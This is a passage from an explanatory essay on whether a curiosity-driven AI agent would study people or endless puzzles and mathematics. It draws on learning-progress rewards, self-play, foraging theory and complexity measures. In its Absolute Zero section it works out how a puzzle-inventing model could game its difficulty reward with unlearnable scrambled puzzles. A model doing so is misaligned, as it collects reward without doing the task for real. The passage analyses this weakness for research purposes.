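Most of the answers have little to do with interesting mathematics. The law x = y holds only in a magma with a single element, and 1,496 of the laws are equivalent to it. One of them is x = y ◇ z, because x doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Every law holds in a magma with one element, so each of these 1,496 laws implies every other law. Together they account for about 86% of the roughly 8.2 million true implications. Only 10,657 of the true implications needed a direct proof, because the rest followed from others.

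The false implications were harder. The participants could refute most of them with a small multiplication table or a formula such as x ◇ y = ax + by, but perhaps two dozen each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean to refute.

Bolan and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the answers from the text of the two laws:

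| Share of answers used for training | Accuracy on unseen answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92.2% |
| 0.5% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 99.7% |

Answering "no" every time would be right about 63% of the time. After the network had seen 1% of the answers, about 13 million more raised its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The complete table of answers also compresses to 40 kilobytes, or about one bit for every 70 answers. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions of the answers would therefore collect nearly all its reward at the beginning.

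The agent could move on to longer laws, such as the 57,882 that use the operation exactly five times, which give more than three billion further questions. But Bolan and colleagues think their network might already predict many of the answers. If so, the agent would have far more questions but not much more to learn. An agent rewarded for finding proofs would do better, because it could still learn from the two dozen hard cases. These make up about a millionth of the total, too few to affect the network's accuracy.

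People did find some of the results interesting. In one class of magmas, every finite example seems to have n² or 2n² elements, and nobody has proved why. *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026) says the exhaustive approach made obscure laws suddenly look meaningful, such as the "Asterix law", which implies the "Obelix law" in every finite magma but not in every infinite one. A learner that skipped everything that looked dull in advance might have missed this. Tao and Damek Davis have since set up a competition, described in Tao's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, to see how far people can distil the 22 million results into a short, readable "cheat sheet".

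### Measuring mathematical interest

Researchers have been trying for half a century to write programs that choose which mathematics to pursue. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1977, used 243 hand-written rules of thumb to explore sets and numbers. Simon Colton's HR, from 2000, built new concepts from old ones in a few ways and rated them with hand-written measures of interest. One measure, comprehensibility, favours concepts that take few steps to construct.

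In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared HR's measures of interest with ones that a program had evolved. Their agent builds new concepts from a few starting definitions. From multiplication, for example, it can define "x divides y" as "there is some z such that x times z is y". It uses a measure of interest to help choose which concept to develop next. They scored each measure by running the agent with it for a minute and counting how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook it found.

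The system evolved new measures by having a language model repeatedly rewrite short scoring programs and keeping those that led to the most discoveries. In one version, a language model also picked out useful pieces of successful programs for later programs to reuse.

| How the agent chose | Found, starting from zero and counting | Found, starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 |
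| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Equal mix of five HR measures | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Evolved measure | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Evolved measure with reusable pieces | 9.6 | 24.0 |

A preference for simple concepts, which uses no human data, did nearly twice as well as random choice. The evolved measures did much better when the agent knew some arithmetic, but even with the best one it found only about 13% of the textbook's items. The system selected these measures for rediscovering the textbook's contents, so the experiment can't show that an agent would discover human mathematics without human guidance.

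Progress also slowed in two of the three settings that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested. The version with reusable pieces improved quickly but levelled off below the simpler version, because the language model kept reusing the same pieces. Some of the best measures gave equality far too high a score, and the agent filled its theory with redundant or empty statements. When it did discover prime numbers, it had usually accumulated so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with the primes.

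Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, started from mathematicians' choices instead. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, records which theorems its contributors list as main results, which appear on lists such as "100 theorems", and which have names. Gangloff fitted a simple formula to features of each theorem's statement and proof. Given a theorem that people had singled out and another from the same subfield that they had not, the formula ranked the first higher 78% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of choice. Adding how often later proofs used each theorem made no difference to the accuracy.

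The formula favours theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, especially proofs that rest on a deep chain of earlier results from several subfields. A single set of weights worked almost as well as separate weights for each of the three kinds of choice. It also worked for some of the choices recorded in two other libraries. So mathematicians seem to share much of their taste, and much of it is visible in the structure of the mathematics. A machine could calculate these features without reading anything about people, but it would need a reason to weight them as mathematicians do.

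Rewarding an agent for producing high-scoring theorems would also be risky. A statement about the colour of one cell in the trillionth row of Rule 110 is very short and may have an extremely long proof, but hardly anyone would care about it. Gangloff notes that any single measure of this kind has obvious counterexamples.

Small variations are an even greater problem. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the text around the original, the formula picked the real theorem 33% of the time, against 21% for guessing. Even this small advantage came from quirks in how the language model wrote each type of variant, and it mostly disappeared on types the formula had not seen. The formula can tell an important theorem from an ordinary one, but not reliably from a near copy. An agent that generates its own mathematics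 will produce near copies constantly, much like the endless layouts of forks and knives that worried OMNI's designers.

New definitions are also hard to judge. Ranking pairs of definitions by their features gave the correct order only 61% of the time, and how people later used the definitions was a better guide. An agent may have to keep a definition for a while before it can tell whether the definition was worth having.

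### Who posed the problems in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an unreleased model had produced 722 manuscripts of new mathematics, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI reports that the results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important claim about the limits of computation, and a solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Each result took about three hours of computing on average.

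The manuscripts show that a machine can make progress on a huge range of mathematics, but not what it would choose to study, because OpenAI gave the model its problems. There were roughly 4,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the model mostly got a single prompt for each.

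OpenAI's staff selected the problems. The team built new tests from unsolved problems in research mathematics because earlier models had mastered school competition problems, according to the Czech broadcaster's report *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on The New York Times. Mathematicians posed the best-known ones, such as the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Mathematicians also posed many of the ten problems that OpenAI's Astra model had solved that August. The list in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes three of Paul Erdős's problems and conjectures by Alain Connes and Eugène Ehrhart.

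People had therefore filtered the mathematics before the model started, and they did so again afterwards, when OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. A purely curious agent would not have people filtering the mathematics for it.

It is unclear how long people can keep supplying good problems. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), fears that AI is mining fruitful open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". He also worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour can now set off an enormous AI effort to solve the problem first.

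Mathematicians still pose problems quickly. dlscience (2026) extracted 890 conjectures from papers that appeared between 2 February and 17 March 2026, or about 20 a day. At that rate, people would pose another 4,000 in less than seven months. But a conjecture in a recent paper may not be a fruitful problem in Tao's sense, and solving it may not bring much insight. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal have warned that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics.

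### A model that writes its own puzzles

Some systems generate their own problems. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011), an early design of this kind, always tackles the easiest problem it can't yet solve. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models and traces it back to Schmidhuber's work. A single model invents programming puzzles and solves them.

Each puzzle is based on a program, an input and the resulting output. The training repeats these steps:

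1. The model looks at a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The system hides part of the puzzle. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
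4. The model makes several attempts, and the interpreter marks them.
5. The system rewards the model for correct answers and for inventing a puzzle of suitable difficulty, then updates it.

The reward for inventing a puzzle depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed. It is 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise. With eight attempts, a puzzle that the model solves seven times gets 0.125, one it solves four times gets 0.5, and one it solves once gets 0.875. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues call it a learnability reward and describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

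The reward also measures difficulty instead of learning progress, so it could bring back the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a program scrambles a number through thousands of rounds of arithmetic and outputs a digit from 0 to 7. It gives the same output every time, so the interpreter accepts it. A model that can't follow the calculation has to guess and is right one time in eight. If the model gets eight attempts, the puzzle earns an average reward of about 0.53, slightly more than a puzzle the model can solve half the time. The model could keep inventing these puzzles and collecting the reward without learning anything.

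A reward for actual learning progress would fall to zero, but measuring that progress takes a lot of computation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that finding out how much a model learns from one item may require a whole round of training, and that it is hard to tell which items in a large batch caused an improvement.

Absolute Zero also lacks PowerPlay's check on old skills, so a puzzle that the model has forgotten how to solve reliably becomes rewarding again.

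### Improvement, plateaus and trivial variation

Absolute Zero nevertheless worked well in the experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on programming and mathematics problems that people had written, which the models had not practised during this training. The figures are average scores in per cent for three sizes of the same coding model:

| Parameters | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
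| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems people selected. Training on its puzzles therefore gave it skills that were useful beyond those puzzles.

On tests similar to its own puzzles, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. But each step used 384 examples, so the models had trained on only about 77,000 by then. The larger models might have levelled off later.

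The models probably relied heavily on their earlier training on human text and code. They invented exercises that a programming teacher might set, such as manipulating strings or calculating the area of a triangle. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only to solve puzzles, and no longer to invent better ones, its final score fell by just 1.4 points. It fell by 3.0 points when they stopped showing the model its earlier puzzles, possibly because the new ones became less varied. So the instruction to write something different seems to have mattered more than the learnability reward.

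Losing variety over a longer run is a known risk. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that models trained naively on their own output tend to deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Absolute Zero has some protection, because the interpreter checks every answer. But a puzzle with a correct answer can still be trivial, and the interpreter can't detect near copies of earlier puzzles with different numbers.

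The models may also be getting more reliable without learning to do anything new. A puzzle earns no reward unless the model already solves it at least once, so the training mainly turns occasional successes into regular ones. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses Absolute Zero's code with the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models to investigate whether self-play can take them beyond what the original models could do. If it can't, useful puzzles will run out once the model reliably solves everything it used to solve by luck. The process can continue if regular success on one kind of puzzle makes it possible to succeed occasionally on a harder kind.

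The larger models gained more, which gives some reason to expect the second outcome. In the Rule 54 experiments, a network with enough computation could simulate the automaton and had little left to learn from it. A stronger puzzle-writer, however, can write harder puzzles, so its supply of useful puzzles may grow as it improves. Factors other than size also matter, since an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family gained only 3.2 points.

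## Whether endless patterns yield progress fast enough to hold attention

An endless supply of puzzles or automata will hold the attention of an agent rewarded for learning progress only if it keeps yielding faster progress than anything else the agent could study.

### How much a fixed set of data can yield

Compression progress on data that never change has a limit. Take a history that needs 1,000 bits at first, and three rounds of learning that shorten it to 700, 650 and 640 bits. The rewards are 300, 50 and 10. They add up to 360, the difference between the first length and the last, because the length after one round is also the length before the next. For a fixed history h and T rounds of learning, the total reward is

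C(p(0), h) − C(p(T), h) ≤ C(p(0), h),

since no code has a negative length. The agent can never earn more than 1,000 bits from this history, however deep its patterns go, so its rewards must eventually stop or shrink towards nothing.

Counting running time doesn't remove the limit. Under Schmidhuber's time-sensitive variant, the agent can earn at most 50 bits by speeding up a program that takes 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) steps.

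New data raise the limit on total reward, but only by the number of bits needed to store them when they arrive. An agent that takes in 100,000 bits per second can't average more than 100,000 bits of reward per second. A new row of an automaton that the agent can already predict takes almost no bits to store, so it adds almost nothing to the possible reward. Progress in skills is limited too, since a success rate can rise by at most 100 percentage points. An agent that has mastered its tasks therefore needs new ones.

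A similar limit applies to agents that start with a probability for each possible world and are rewarded for information about which one they are in. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves that such an agent can expect to gain no more total information than the entropy of its starting beliefs. If it starts with a million equally likely worlds, it can expect at most about 20 bits over its lifetime. With infinitely many possible worlds, that entropy can be infinite. To keep the total finite, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore requires either finite entropy or discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.

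### People against puzzles

An example with invented numbers shows how an agent might choose between a source that runs down and one that never ends. After n hours of studying human affairs, the agent makes progress at 50·n^(−1.5) bits per hour, which is 50 after the first hour, 1.6 after ten and 0.05 after a hundred.

The alternative is an endless series of puzzle families. Each family has 10 bits to learn, and the agent learns half of what remains every 5 hours, so its learning rate at the start of each family is 10 · ln 2 / 5 ≈ 1.39 bits per hour.

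If switching is free, the agent can always get 1.39 bits per hour by opening a new family. It leaves people when they no longer offer that much:

50·n^(−1.5) = 1.39, which gives n ≈ 11 hours.

At that point the agent switches from people to new puzzles because it can learn faster from the puzzles. It still has about 30 bits to learn about people, three times as much as a whole family of puzzles contains, but the next 10 would take more than 13 hours. It can get 10 bits from new puzzles in about 7 hours.

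An agent that can switch freely between families of puzzles would also learn only the beginning of each family and never finish any. Progress on a family slows as soon as the agent starts learning it, so a new family always offers slightly faster progress.

Real agents have to find or write the next family and work out what it is about. A model that invents its own puzzles, like the one in Absolute Zero, spends computation on every new puzzle. If each switch takes an hour, the agent has to decide how long to stay with one family before moving to the next.

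### When to leave

Ecologists studied the same problem in animals that feed in one patch, such as a bush, and then travel to another. Eric Charnov published their answer, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) explains that an animal can get the most energy by leaving a patch when its current rate of reward there falls below the average for the whole environment.

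The average has to include travelling time. In the notation of *The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task*, f(T) is the amount gained in T hours in a patch, and t is the time it takes to get there. The average rate is f(T) / (t + T), and it is highest when

f′(T) = f(T) / (t + T).

The left side is the rate at the moment of leaving. Staying longer raises the average while this rate is above it, and lowers the average once the rate falls below it.

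For the puzzle families, t is 1 hour and f(T) is 10·(1 − 2^(−T/5)):

| Hours in each family | Bits learned | Average per hour, with the switch | Rate when leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The agent does best by spending about 3.5 hours on each family and leaving more than half of it unlearned. It now gains only 0.85 bits per hour from puzzles on average, so it stays with people for about 15 hours instead of 11.

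People also keep doing new things. Suppose these add 1 bit per hour to what the agent can learn while it watches. Its progress on people then never falls below 1 bit per hour. When switching to puzzles takes an hour, they yield only 0.85 bits per hour, so the agent never leaves. It would leave after about 26 hours if switching took no time, because puzzles would then yield 1.39 bits per hour.

The agent might still return to human affairs if it can catch up on what it missed. Suppose people keep records of events, and the agent can learn from these at 5 bits per hour. It then needs 12 minutes to catch up on each hour of events, and during that time it learns faster than it would from puzzles. If it loses nothing by switching, it would spend about a fifth of its time on human affairs.

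It would also come back if the puzzles became too familiar. If earlier practice left only 5 bits to learn in each new family, the puzzles would start at 0.69 bits per hour. The agent would then study people for about 6 more hours before its rate of learning from them fell that low.

*Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* lists humans, monkeys, seals and plants among the organisms that behave as the theorem predicts. Some evidence suggests that the theorem also describes how people and monkeys look for information. In *Visuospatial information foraging describes search behavior in learning latent environmental features*, people and monkeys searched a grid for hidden shapes and tended to move to a different part of it when they were getting less information than average. People who followed this pattern more closely learned the shapes faster,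 though the researchers call this finding exploratory.

### How long to wait for the next advance

The agent in the example knows its learning curves in advance. A real agent has to guess from its past progress whether more will follow. Herrmann and Schmidhuber address this problem in their theorem that the chance of a breakthrough falls exponentially with the effort spent since the last one.

When more effort reveals a shorter description of a string of data, they call it a drop. Let t be the level of effort the agent has reached and m the level at which the last drop occurred. The chance of another drop is then roughly

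2^(−(t − m)),

give or take a factor that depends on the length of the data. When the gap is 10, the chance is about one in a thousand, and when it is 20, about one in a million.

This holds under either of two assumptions about where the data come from. The Length Prior treats the string as typed at random, while the Algorithmic Prior treats it as the output of a randomly typed program, which makes hidden regularities more likely. Suppose the shortest known description of a string is 1,000 bits when t is 200. If that length drops again, the expected saving is only about 2 bits under the Length Prior but about 400 under the Algorithmic Prior. Another drop is also about 800 times more likely under the Algorithmic Prior.

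A third assumption, the Speed Prior, favours strings that a program can produce quickly. Under it, the agent has almost no chance of further progress, because it would already have found any fast way to produce the string.

The theorem doesn't say how many hours an agent should wait, because t isn't measured in hours. It corresponds to the longest time that any program of t bits can run before it halts, and this time eventually grows faster than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that most of these running times are physically impossible, so they also tested the idea on three simple kinds of computer:

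- 2-Tag systems repeatedly read the first symbol of a string, add symbols to the end according to a rule, and delete the first two. The test covered about 120 million sets of rules.
- Rule 110 ran on a ring of 512 cells from about 34 million starting rows. A run ended when any row appeared for a second time, and that row was the output.
- Brainfuck is a tiny programming language with eight one-character instructions. The test used seven of them and about 2.3 billion programs.

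Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. When several programs produced the same output, a drop occurred when a shorter program took longer to produce it. In all three systems, the more time had passed since the last drop, the less progress remained on average. The Speed Prior's predictions were less pessimistic than in theory, especially for Rule 110, where even the fastest programs take a while.

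The Rule 110 test doesn't show that a curious agent would get bored with Rule 110. Herrmann and Schmidhuber used the automaton as a computer and measured progress on its outputs, but an agent watching it would look for regularities in how the rows develop. Their starting rows were also at most 25 bits long, so no output could yield more than about 25 bits of progress. That is too little to test whether a very deep source keeps yielding progress.

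If the result carries over to practical learning, an agent should pay more attention to how recently it made progress than to how much it made. That would favour sources with small, frequent advances, such as generated puzzles, over sources with large, rare ones, which may include much of human history.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that the Game of Life and the Mandelbrot set are exceptions, with drops that continue steadily across many orders of magnitude of complexity. They call this property "scale-free emergence".

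Even if they are right, such an object could yield progress too slowly to hold an agent's attention. Say it yields 10 bits after 1 hour, another 10 after 10 hours, another 10 after 100 hours, and so on forever. Between the tenth hour and the hundredth, the agent makes only 0.11 bits of progress per hour, so it would learn faster by going back to the puzzles, at 0.85 bits per hour. The logarithmic growth that Finzi and colleagues proved for epiplexity has a similar shape. Such an object could still hold the attention of an agent whose computing power grew tenfold between advances, because each advance would then take about as long as the last.

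### How real systems estimate progress

Most systems that use learning progress to choose what to practise rely on future progress resembling recent progress. *PAC* (2026), a method for training language models on several tasks, measures progress by the slope of a straight line fitted to each task's average reward over recent training steps. This works only for tasks the model has practised recently. With endless possible tasks, the model will never have tried most of them.

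Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, addressed this by training a language model to predict the agent's success on any task from its description. The system also keeps earlier versions of this predictor. To estimate progress on a task g, it compares the success rate that the current version predicts with the one that an older version predicts:

estimated progress = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

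The predictor learns which tasks are alike, so practice on one task changes the estimates for similar ones. The system chooses all tasks at random at first, but by the end it chooses 20% at random and the rest in proportion to their estimated progress.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game where the agent picks up objects, uses water to grow plants, and raises first herbivores and then carnivores. Of the 25,000 tasks, 80% were impossible because something the agent needed was missing, and only 0.1% involved carnivores. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach at least 90% success on every kind of task without using human-made task groups. Tracking each task separately never led to mastery of the carnivore tasks. A version with expert-defined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, partly because all the impossible tasks were in one group, which made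 them easy to avoid.

On tasks the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked tasks separately. MAGELLAN's error was much larger on carnivore tasks, at 0.30.

A predictor like this could keep an agent from working through endless near copies of the same pattern. After a thousand similar puzzles, it should predict no progress on the next one. But it may do little to get the agent to start on an unfamiliar subject. When Gaven and colleagues swapped in new tasks while the agent was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had no advantage because every estimate was zero.

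An agent that knew nothing about people would be in a similar position, except that it would have puzzles to work on. If one task in a thousand involved people and it chose 20% of its tasks at random, it would spend only about 0.02% of its practice on people until it began to make progress with them.

### When the fastest progress is not the best choice

Choosing whatever currently offers the fastest progress can be the best policy in simple cases. Mathematicians study such choices as bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options. In *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018) restate a result by Heidari and others that if each option's reward can only fall, and only when the player picks that option, always picking the highest current reward gives the largest total.

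Even a player who knows only the last reward from each option loses little. If there are K options, rewards don't vary randomly, and each use lowers an option's reward by at most L, the loss is at most L·(K − 1). But this bound gives no guarantee when there are endlessly many puzzle families, because K has no limit.

The policy can also fail if some options change on their own, as *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) shows. Suppose an agent has 20 hours. Puzzles offer 1 bit per hour for the first 10 hours of study, whenever the agent does them. An event among people offers 0.9 bits per hour, but only for the next 10 hours. If the agent starts with the puzzles because they are faster, it earns 10 bits, and by then the event is over. If it watches the event first, it earns 19 bits in all. A farsighted agent therefore has some reason to study people first,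 since an election or the last speaker of a language may be gone later, while automata will still be there.

The result that Seznec and colleagues cite also assumes that progress never speeds up, which is false for many subjects. A learner may get nothing from speech until it knows some words. Learning one skill can also help with another. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that picking the task with the fastest progress is guaranteed to be best if all tasks matter equally, practising one doesn't immediately affect performance on the others, and practice doesn't change how much the agent can learn later.

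To give an agent some foresight, they had a language model judge before training which tasks would help with which others, and which skills would show that the agent was ready for a task. They tested this in Craftax, a survival and crafting game, with 256 goals described in words. In one set of experiments only a single goal counted, but the agent could practise the others. After about 1.5 billion steps, the average success rates over five runs were:

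| Goal | Learning progress alone | With foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth goal, defeating a skeleton, foresight mainly made learning faster. An agent that practised only the target goal ended with no success on any of the four. An agent using randomly shuffled judgements about which tasks help each other kept some of the benefit, but in its successful runs for the dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled judgements happened to favour a useful first step.

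A purely curious agent has no single target, so its situation is closer to the experiments in which all 256 goals counted equally. In those experiments, foresight sped up the early stages but made little difference by the end, unless the agent could reuse what it had learned for one goal as a step towards another. When it could, it succeeded 31.3% of the time with foresight and 25.5% without.

A curious agent with foresight could therefore choose to study people even if its progress were slow at first. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that learning to read takes 40 hours at only 0.1 bits per hour, but that afterwards human books raise the agent's progress on puzzles from 0.85 to 1.25 bits per hour. The agent makes 30 bits less progress while learning to read than it would have made on puzzles, and it makes up the difference in the next 75 hours. But it might read only books about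 puzzles, and it could equally choose to study mathematics first if that sped up everything else.

### How discounting changes the choice

Learning to read may not be worth it for an agent that discounts the future. If the agent values each hour's progress 2% less than the previous hour's, it loses about 21 bits in present value during the 40 hours of slow progress and gains only about 9 from the faster progress afterwards, so it would stay with its puzzles.

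Viteri and colleagues give an example where discounting alone makes an agent care how soon it learns something. An alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never, and at the start the agent can check whether it will ever ring. With the probabilities they chose, the agent expects 2 bits of information in total whether it checks or waits. If it values all future rewards equally, it has no reason to check, but with any discounting it prefers to check because the information comes sooner.

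Discounting also affects the order in which an agent learns things. Carrasco-Davis and Masís (2023), in *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, calculated how a network should spread its effort to maximize its discounted performance over all of training. The best strategy was to work on the easier parts of a task first, then make a sustained effort on the harder ones. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) finds that heavier discounting reduces the total effort worth putting into learning. These networks are rewarded for performance rather than progress, but the results suggest that an agent that discounts heavily may never reach subjects whose rewards come late.

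All these calculations use exponential discounting, which reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for every hour of delay. Looks argues that people discount hyperbolically instead, dividing a reward t units of time away by roughly 1 + t. Suppose an agent can choose between a puzzle worth 1 bit and a book worth 1.5 bits an hour later. Ten hours before the puzzle, the book is worth more to the agent, at 0.125 against 0.091. When the puzzle is available immediately, the puzzle is worth more, at 1 against 0.75. Such an agent could keep planning to read the book and keep choosing another puzzle. An exponential discounter doesn't reverse its preference like this, so if learning to read isn't worth starting today, it won't be tomorrow either unless the puzzles start to yield less.

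## Whether any general measure ranks human affairs first

The learning rates in these examples are invented, and they determine whether the agent studies people or puzzles. Designers wouldn't have to guess these rates if some general measure of structure or complexity gave human affairs the highest score. They could reward the agent for seeking whatever scores highest, without mentioning people in the formula. Researchers have proposed many such measures, mostly for other purposes. Most of the information-based ones give low scores to both a row of identical digits and a row of coin tosses, and high scores to something in between.

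### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed logical depth in 1988. The depth of a string is the number of steps a program needs to produce it, counting only programs that are as short as possible or nearly so. A sequence of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program just prints it. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe depth in terms of time limits. For a deep string, the shortest program that can output it within r steps keeps getting shorter as r increases, even when r is already very large.

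Depth handles the puzzle in Looks's paper well. The shortest program for a pseudorandom generator's output consists of the generator and its seed. This program runs quickly, so the output is shallow however long the seed is.

Automata can be very deep, though. The millionth row of Rule 30, started from a single live cell, is about two million cells wide. A very short program can produce it, but unless there is a shortcut, that program has to update about a trillion cells. A limited learner would see only noise in the row, so depth can be high even where such a learner can make no progress.

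Mathematics can be deep too. A very short program could produce the table of 22 million answers from the Equational Theories Project. It would list the 4,694 laws, search through all possible proofs, and stop once it had proved as many implications as there are true ones. The program must contain that number, about 8.2 million, which takes 23 bits to write down. Any implication still unproved when the program stops is false. The search would take an enormous amount of time, so the table is deep unless an equally short program is much faster.

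The human record is probably deep as well. Bennett thought of depth as work already done that the receiver of a message doesn't have to repeat, and a library holds the results of a great deal of trial and error. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a rough guess, eight billion brains perform about 10²⁵ a second. That is ten trillion times the work behind the row of Rule 30. By this estimate, human affairs would be much deeper than any automaton that an agent could run on one computer.

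This estimate assumes that a nearly shortest program for the record would have to repeat all that thinking, and nobody knows whether it would. Most of what happens in brains leaves no trace in any record. A coral reef also has a very long history, so depth might rank it above automata for the same reason. And no agent could use depth directly as a reward, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

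### Sophistication and effective complexity

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, separates a description into a regular part and a random part and measures only the regular part. In the version that Finzi and colleagues give, one looks for a set S of strings in which the string x is a typical member. "Typical" means that

K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c,

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given S, |S| is the number of strings in the set, and c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest description of any such set. For coin tosses, S can be the set of all strings of the same length, which takes very few bits to describe.

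A million-step run of Rule 110 on a ring of 64 cells, from a random starting row, has a low score. S can be the set of all such runs, one for each starting row, and a very short program can describe that set. The starting row counts as random, and the gliders add nothing to the score because they follow from the rule. A list of all the theorems that follow from some axioms has a low score for the same reason.

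The human record might also score low. Finzi and colleagues use the example of two fluids mixing. The swirls look complicated, but a few physical laws and suitable random starting data could reproduce them, given unlimited computation. If the same is true of the world as a whole, history is a short program plus a vast amount of random data. They add that the time needed to produce a highly sophisticated string grows faster than any computable function of its sophistication. So if a computer could simulate history in anything close to the time the universe has taken, history can't be very sophisticated.

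Nobody could prove the opposite either. Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above some fixed limit. It therefore can't prove that the string's sophistication is above roughly that limit. According to Finzi and colleagues, the limit is often at most a few thousand.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd defined effective complexity as the length of a concise description of a thing's regularities. Gell-Mann accepted that somebody has to judge which regularities matter. A historian of a war would include the alliances and treat the soldiers' fingerprints as accidents, while a fingerprint examiner would do the reverse. If the historian is the judge, human affairs may well rank first, but that preference comes from the historian.

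### Predictive information

William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby proposed in 2001 to measure a sequence's complexity by how much we can learn about its future from its past. Their measure, predictive information, is the number of bits that the last N symbols provide about everything that follows. It is zero for coin tosses. It is one bit for a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 and starts at random with either digit, because we learn only which digit comes next.

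They distinguished three kinds of growth as N increases. Predictive information can stop growing, as it does for 0101…. It can grow logarithmically, when the number of unknown quantities to estimate is fixed. With one unknown, such as the bias of a coin, it grows as ½ log₂ N, or about 10 bits after a million tosses. It can also grow as a power of N, when looking further into the past keeps revealing new things that matter for the future.

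Human writing may be of the third kind. In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined experiments in which Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of a text. Hilberg conjectured that predictive information in text grows roughly as the square root of its length, so a text 100 times as long would contain 10 times as much. Shannon's experiments used at most about 100 letters of context, so applying the conjecture to whole libraries is a very large extrapolation.

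If Hilberg is right, predictive information ranks text far above automata and mathematics. The past of an automaton on a ring of 64 cells, with a rule the observer knows, can contain at most 64 bits about the future, because the present row determines everything that follows. A list of theorems from known axioms has no predictive information for an observer with unlimited time, who can already work out the whole list. If the observer were unsure which of 1,000 sets of axioms had generated the list, the list would have at most 10 bits.

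However, the automaton's low score comes from assuming an observer that can compute every consequence of the rule. Under this assumption, Rule 15 also scores higher than Rule 54, which is odd because Rule 15 only shifts the row by one cell and swaps its 0s and 1s, while Rule 54 produces gliders and collisions. Rule 15 gets the full 64 bits because it preserves every difference between starting rows, and Rule 54 gets less because it merges some starting rows.

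Text's high score doesn't depend on people either. Łukasz Dębowski, who studies the mathematics of language, described an artificial source that shows this. The source has a fixed record of one coin toss for each of infinitely many numbered facts. It repeatedly picks a number, with small numbers much more likely than large ones, and reports the result for that number. If the chance of picking number k is proportional to 1/k², a million reports cover well over a thousand different facts, and the predictive information grows as the square root of the number of reports. This source might therefore share the top rank with text, even though it only reports coin tosses.

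### Energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson ranks systems by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system per second. Chaisson's approximate figures, converted to watts per kilogram, do put human society first:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Animals | 2 |
| The human brain | 15 |
| Human society | 50 |

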